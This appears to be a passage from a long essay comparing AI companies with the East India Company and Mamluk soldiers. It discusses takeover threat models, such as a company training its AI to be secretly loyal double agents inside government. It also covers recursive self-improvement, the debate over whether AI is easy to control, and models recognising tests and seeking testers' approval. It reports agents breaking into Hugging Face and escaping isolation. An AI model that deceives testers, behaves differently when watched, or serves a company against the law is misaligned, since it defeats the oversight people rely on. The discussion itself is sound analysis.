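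An AI company could combine a corporation's money and legal rights with a staff that has the four properties, as in Patel's imagined firm. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that the leading company might then become more powerful than the state. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and armies may come to depend on it too.

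This is tolerable while several companies have similar systems, because a government can use one company's AI to check another's. The leaders are now only a few months apart, but Cotra argues that this gap could become huge once AI does most AI research. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when AI starts to make its research ten times faster. Three months later, when its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made as much progress as would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, but it stays that far behind. If AI only doubled the pace of research, the gap would be six months' worth of progress at the old pace.

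Cotra sees two ways the leader could use such a gap. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces while training it to be loyal to the company, filling the government with double agents. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

As Cotra says, all of this depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability in AI research to far beyond it. The bottleneck formula gives a reason to doubt that this will happen, since a tenfold speed-up requires AI to accelerate more than 90 percent of the work. Rivals may also catch up by hiring staff or learning from published results. A company that wanted drones or missiles would need factories, test sites and suppliers, which officials might notice. Cyberattacks are more worrying because they would need none of these.

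Keeping several companies level would prevent the gap, but Cotra points out that it is hard to arrange and that a tight race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would check that they complied. The government would also learn from the first rule how capable the best systems were, which it might otherwise not know.

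A reader named Linch commented on the essay that governments would more likely nationalize AI companies first, wholly or in part, and decide for themselves what the models should aim for. Governments can move fast in an emergency. The United States took over its railroads in December 1917, less than nine months after it entered the First World War. But when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them within two months because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Britain took 101 years after Plassey to end Company rule, and did so only after a rebellion.

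Nationalization is therefore plausible only if officials see the danger while the company still depends on them. Linch acknowledges that it brings its own risk of concentrated power, and Forethought's coup scenarios include a head of state who commands loyal AI systems. Parliament divided control of India between ministers and directors for most of the period, whereas a president who took over the leading AI company might not have to share control.

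### What governments still hold

For now, governments have more power over AI companies than Parliament had over the Company in 1773. The Company's soldiers and tax collectors were half a year away by ship. Police can reach most of an AI company's directors, engineers and computers, which are usually in the United States. Other countries have much less power over an American company, though they can fine it or close their markets to it.

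Officials also have leverage over AI companies because data centers need electricity. A large data center uses as much power as a city, so its owner needs a grid connection and permission to build. Some companies install their own generators to avoid waiting for a connection, but these still need fuel and permits. Elon Musk's xAI needed an air-quality permit from the county health department for the gas turbines it installed at its Memphis site.

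TSMC makes most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, so a few governments acting together could stop the supply of new chips, although chips already in use would keep running. It is less certain that those governments would act. Jagannathan (2026), in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, observes that the United States quickly softened its limits on foreign access to advanced chips and AI tools because the limits hurt its own companies. He doubts that any government will weaken companies it relies on in its rivalry with other states.

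Courts can break up a company, as they did with Standard Oil in 1911, and a settlement with the government split up AT&T in 1984. But courts are slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, and in September 2025 the judge decided not to make Google sell its browser. A state without such procedures can act faster. In November 2020, China's regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start, though Jagannathan notes that China did not let Alibaba wither.

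Contracts give governments less control over AI companies than they seem to. OpenAI's Pentagon contract is worth $200 million, according to NDTV, a small sum for a company that Jagannathan describes as close to a trillion-dollar valuation. Anthropic risked its military business rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Contracts also make governments dependent on the companies. Ukraine could not easily have given up Starlink during the war, and a ministry that runs on one company's AI would find it just as hard to cancel its contract.

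A financial crisis would give governments a better opportunity to gain some control over an AI company. Jagannathan expects that OpenAI would be rescued if it ran out of money, because too many others have invested in its success. Parliament used the 1773 rescue to put its own appointees in charge of Bengal. A government that saved an AI company could ask for inspectors, a seat on the board or control over who may use its best models.

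Governments no longer have the charter as a means of controlling companies. Modern law lets almost anyone form a company that lasts indefinitely, which Bogart counts as progress because merchants no longer have to buy a king's favor. But it also means that no AI company has to return to a legislature to justify its powers. A license to train or run the largest models could restore that duty if it expired regularly. The East India Company's charters ran for up to twenty years, but an AI license would have to be far shorter, since an AI company could change more in two years than the East India Company did in twenty.

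## How the properties combine, and how they help human overseers

Even a two-year license could be too long if AI systems began to build the machines they run on. Copying alone does not let them do that. A company can fill all its chips with instances in an afternoon, but then it has to wait for people to make more chips. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a 2026 essay, expects the effective workforces of the leading American developers to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, the vast majority of them AI. The AI workers would all still stop if the people who run the data centers cut the power.

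Speed and merging make it harder for human operators to shut an AI system down. A fast system leaves its operator less time to notice a problem. When several separate models share the work, the operator can stop the one that misbehaves and keep the rest running, but a merged system has to be stopped entirely or not at all. Even so, AI systems need people to supply electricity and spare parts until they also become independent of human labor.

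### Growth that feeds itself

If AI systems and robots could do all the mining, building and repair themselves, AI labor would produce more AI labor. Let A be the number of AI workers, counting each one together with its share of the chips, robots, mines and power plants that keep it going. If each worker adds to the total at a constant rate g, then

dA/dt = gA.

The number of workers added each year is proportional to the number already there. If there are A₀ workers at the start and they grow at a continuous annual rate g, there are A₀e^(gt) after t years, and the number doubles every 0.69/g years.

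If a million AI workers can build new ones at a rate of 900,000 a year while 200,000 a year wear out, their net growth rate, g, is 0.7. At that rate their number doubles about once a year, and a million workers become a billion in just under ten years. The American colonists also raised their own successors, but by Franklin's estimate their population doubled every 25 years, which gives a g of only about 0.028.

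A single fixed input can stop this growth. Suppose that only human engineers can install the machines that print patterns on chips, and that there are enough engineers to equip 9 million new AI workers a year. The limit starts to matter after 3.3 years, when there are 10 million AI workers. From then on, in millions,

dA/dt = 9 − 0.2A.

The number of AI workers keeps rising, but more slowly each year, because more of them wear out while the engineers install no more than before. It can never pass 45 million, since at that point the 9 million installed each year would only replace the 9 million that wear out. If the engineers went on strike, the AI workforce would shrink by nearly a fifth in the first year.

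Training twice as many engineers would double the ceiling. A robot that could do the engineers' job would remove that ceiling, and growth would resume until something else ran short, such as copper or sites for power plants. Nobody knows what g would be in practice. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a g of 0.7 may be much too high.

### Whether AI research already feeds itself

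AI could also improve itself through software, without new factories. If better AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate rises as AI improves, and progress outpaces the exponential curve above. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress speeds up even if nobody adds more people or chips.

Fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates. Each improvement produces a more capable AI, which helps to find the next improvement, but the next one is usually harder to find. Progress slows if the difficulty grows faster than the help, continues at a steady percentage rate if they grow equally, and accelerates only if the help grows faster.

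Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate both effects. They measure the efficiency of AI methods by how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but so has research effort, counting both staff and experiments. So when methods are twice as efficient, it seems to take about twice the effort to keep up the same percentage rate of progress.

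They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their figures imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make the AI useful enough to double the research effort, which works out at about 15 percent per point. In their formula,

1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r > 0.15.

The 1 is the return to research, r is the proportional gain in research effort per index point, and 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

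The best available estimate of r is 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was probably near zero. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by slightly less than half, but the next stage needs twice as much effort. Progress would then slow unless the company kept adding staff and chips.

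The true figure may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to run. But the recent rate could also be higher than the average over all 16 points. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent rate would be about 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

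Some signs point to a rise. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart that Willison reproduced shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But spending only shows how much researchers use AI, and they could be buying a lot of work that adds little.

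AI agents may also be finding mainly the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and want to measure how much it contributes beyond the low branches. METR tried to measure this using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*). Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR then gave six AI models the highly tuned program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, spending the same money on human work would have produced a 4 percent improvement.

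Cunningham and colleagues describe several changes that could push the loop over the threshold. New models could help more with the parts of research that people still do, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. A developer can also spend its income on chips and data to improve its models, and the better models bring in more income. This second loop could sustain an acceleration even if research alone could not.

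A shortage of compute could weaken both loops, because many better methods help only in very large training runs. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues suppose that capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. If compute is fixed at 10, capability cannot exceed 100, however efficient the methods become.

### What an overseer can do that a sultan could not

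Al-Salih could not test, while he was alive, how his Mamluks would treat his son after his death. The developer of an AI model can simulate a succession thousands of times, with a different heir each time and no memory carried over between tests. If the model would turn on the heir in one case out of a thousand, 3,000 independent tests have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. The result also applies to every instance of the model, whereas testing one Mamluk would have revealed little about the other 999.

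Developers can also undo their mistakes. Within days, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, whereas Parliament could not turn the East India Company back into the trading firm it had been before Plassey. Developers can retrain a model or delete it, and a deleted model leaves behind no friends or resentful followers, as long as nobody has another copy.

Human overseers can also read all of a model's weights and every number it computes as it runs. No ruler has had that kind of access to a servant's mind, although the numbers are much easier to read than to understand.

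Whoever holds the model weights has these powers. A government could use them to keep AI systems within the law, but a dictator could use them to retrain his robot soldiers until none refused an order. This makes easily controlled AI more useful to him than any Mamluk soldier.

### Is AI easy to control?

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope based their 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, on advantages like these, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes their main arguments in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Parents cannot adjust a child's brain directly, so they rely on examples, rewards and punishments. These crude tools still work fairly well, since most people absorb the values of their culture.

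Developers have a better tool in training, which calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight in a model would make the desired behavior more likely, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. Belrose and Pope argue that this would also tend to remove secret plans to harm people, because a model would be using part of its network for such a plan, and training could improve its performance by using that part for its tasks instead. They add that developers can erase a model's memory between experiments, so it can't adapt to the experiments as a person would.

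Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding them. Pope replied that this misses the point, because training changes a model's behavior whether or not anyone understands the model.

Pope is right about how training works, but training can only favor behavior that developers can recognize. Suppose one model aims to help people and another aims to get its testers' approval. They will give the same answers as long as the testers can tell what is helpful, so it isn't obvious why training would favor the first. Pope still expects it to, because he thinks models can easily learn human values and use them in their decisions. He therefore expects AI to be aligned, meaning that it has the aims people want it to have, before it can destroy civilization.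 Soares accepts that AI will understand what people want, but doubts that it will care.

Soares also expects AI systems to work out when a situation is only a test. Al-Salih would have learned nothing from staging his death if his Mamluks had known he was alive. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Newer models may well do better. Noticing a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, but developers can't assume that it will, and more tests of the same kind would not help them find out.

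Byrnes objects that the argument relies on how present models work. Their weights stay fixed while they think, so a test result from Monday still applies on Friday. Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to learn continuously, as people do. Even reading a newspaper would change such a system slightly, so every earlier experiment would be open to question. Developers could save the system each night and restore an earlier version, but they would lose everything it had learned since. A company that relied on constant learning, like the one Patel imagines, would be reluctant to do that.

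The owner has none of these powers over a stolen copy. If the owner retrains or deletes the original, the thief's copy keeps running with the old weights and flaws. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove the owner's limits. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may never learn of the theft.

Developers may also choose not to use the control they have. Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if someone found an easy way to control AI, because some people would still build systems that pursue a goal relentlessly, whether to make money, win a war or see what happens. A strong feedback loop in research would make this worse by leaving less time for testing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control, and that securing and monitoring AI systems would matter much more once they built their own successors.

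### When many rivals have comparable systems

Any lead in AI may be short. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say that rival states can match the most capable AI within months, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also at most a few months behind. If an attacker and a defender can each run 10,000 instances of similar quality, neither gains much advantage from copying or speed.

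Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software security has been through something similar. Programs called fuzzers feed strange inputs to other programs until something breaks, and they have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders could get deeper access to their own systems. The transition was not painless, and in the early years of the web 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

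Fuzzers only find flaws, whereas agents can carry out a whole break-in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Past experience with fuzzers is therefore a weaker guide to how defenders will cope with agents.

Attackers and defenders with equally capable AI systems can also get different results. Suppose a hospital's defenses stop 99.9 percent of break-in attempts, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has about a 10 percent chance of getting in at least once. One who uses copies to try 10,000 times is almost certain to succeed. The hospital would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of 100 to bring the chance back to about 10 percent. AI could help it find and fix its weaknesses, but the hospital has to buy the system, connect it to old equipment and train its staff. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip that slow process. They want governments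 to help schools, hospitals and power companies catch up, though they doubt that the American government is currently good at this.

More compute can also give one side an advantage. If two groups have the same weights, but one can run 100,000 instances and the other 1,000, the first can search for flaws a hundred times as widely. Good AI on both sides also helps little when the defense depends on a slow process. If someone released a new disease, AI might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test and manufacture it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend acting earlier, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

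Even if rival AI systems balanced each other perfectly, people would still be slower than all of them. Similarly, competition between high-frequency trading firms did not protect slower traders in the crash of May 2010.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have a broader reason for thinking that the four properties will make less difference than people expect. They call their view "AI as normal technology", though they compare AI to electricity and don't consider it trivial. As they restate it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability affects society only after a long series of steps. Someone has to turn the model into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to change. Each step has its own speed limit, which a more capable model doesn't remove. American air traffic control, for example,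 still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

If they are right, comparisons with electricity or the factory remain useful, because institutions run by people will still determine the pace of change. They expect gradual effects even if AI capabilities keep improving quickly.

People with access to AI may also use it very little. Almost a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Even heavy use doesn't always replace people. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ethan Zuckerman pointed out in Prospect in 2025 that the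 Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports them for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased the amount of coding far more than the number of finished releases. Kapoor and Narayanan add that American growth has been average and unemployment is below 5 percent.

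Adoption looks very different inside the companies that build AI, as the spending of OpenAI's researchers and the number of agents at Anthropic show. These companies already know how to use the tools and need nobody's permission. Firms can also remove their own bottlenecks, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did when it handed much of its code review to AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. Someone judging the East India Company by its first 150 years would have expected it to remain a trading company, but it went on to rule much of India.

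Narayanan and Kapoor also think developers can keep AI under control even if its aims are wrong, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. People can reject this safety claim while accepting their economics. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes the safety claim and the prediction of slow adoption. OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents in July 2026 counts against the safety claim, though it doesn't show that better-designed barriers would fail.

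The two sides also disagree about how much self-improvement matters. Alexander treats it as central. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design, and in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement. But they say they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, and that if they are wrong, it will probably be about nearly everything rather than a few details.

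Slow adoption protects people only where the danger depends on wide adoption. Millions of businesses have to change before AI can transform an economy, and the executives' answers are good evidence that this takes time. But a coup can succeed with a few battalions, and a break-in needs only one group of agents. So an army or a leading AI company could already depend on AI while most offices hardly use it.
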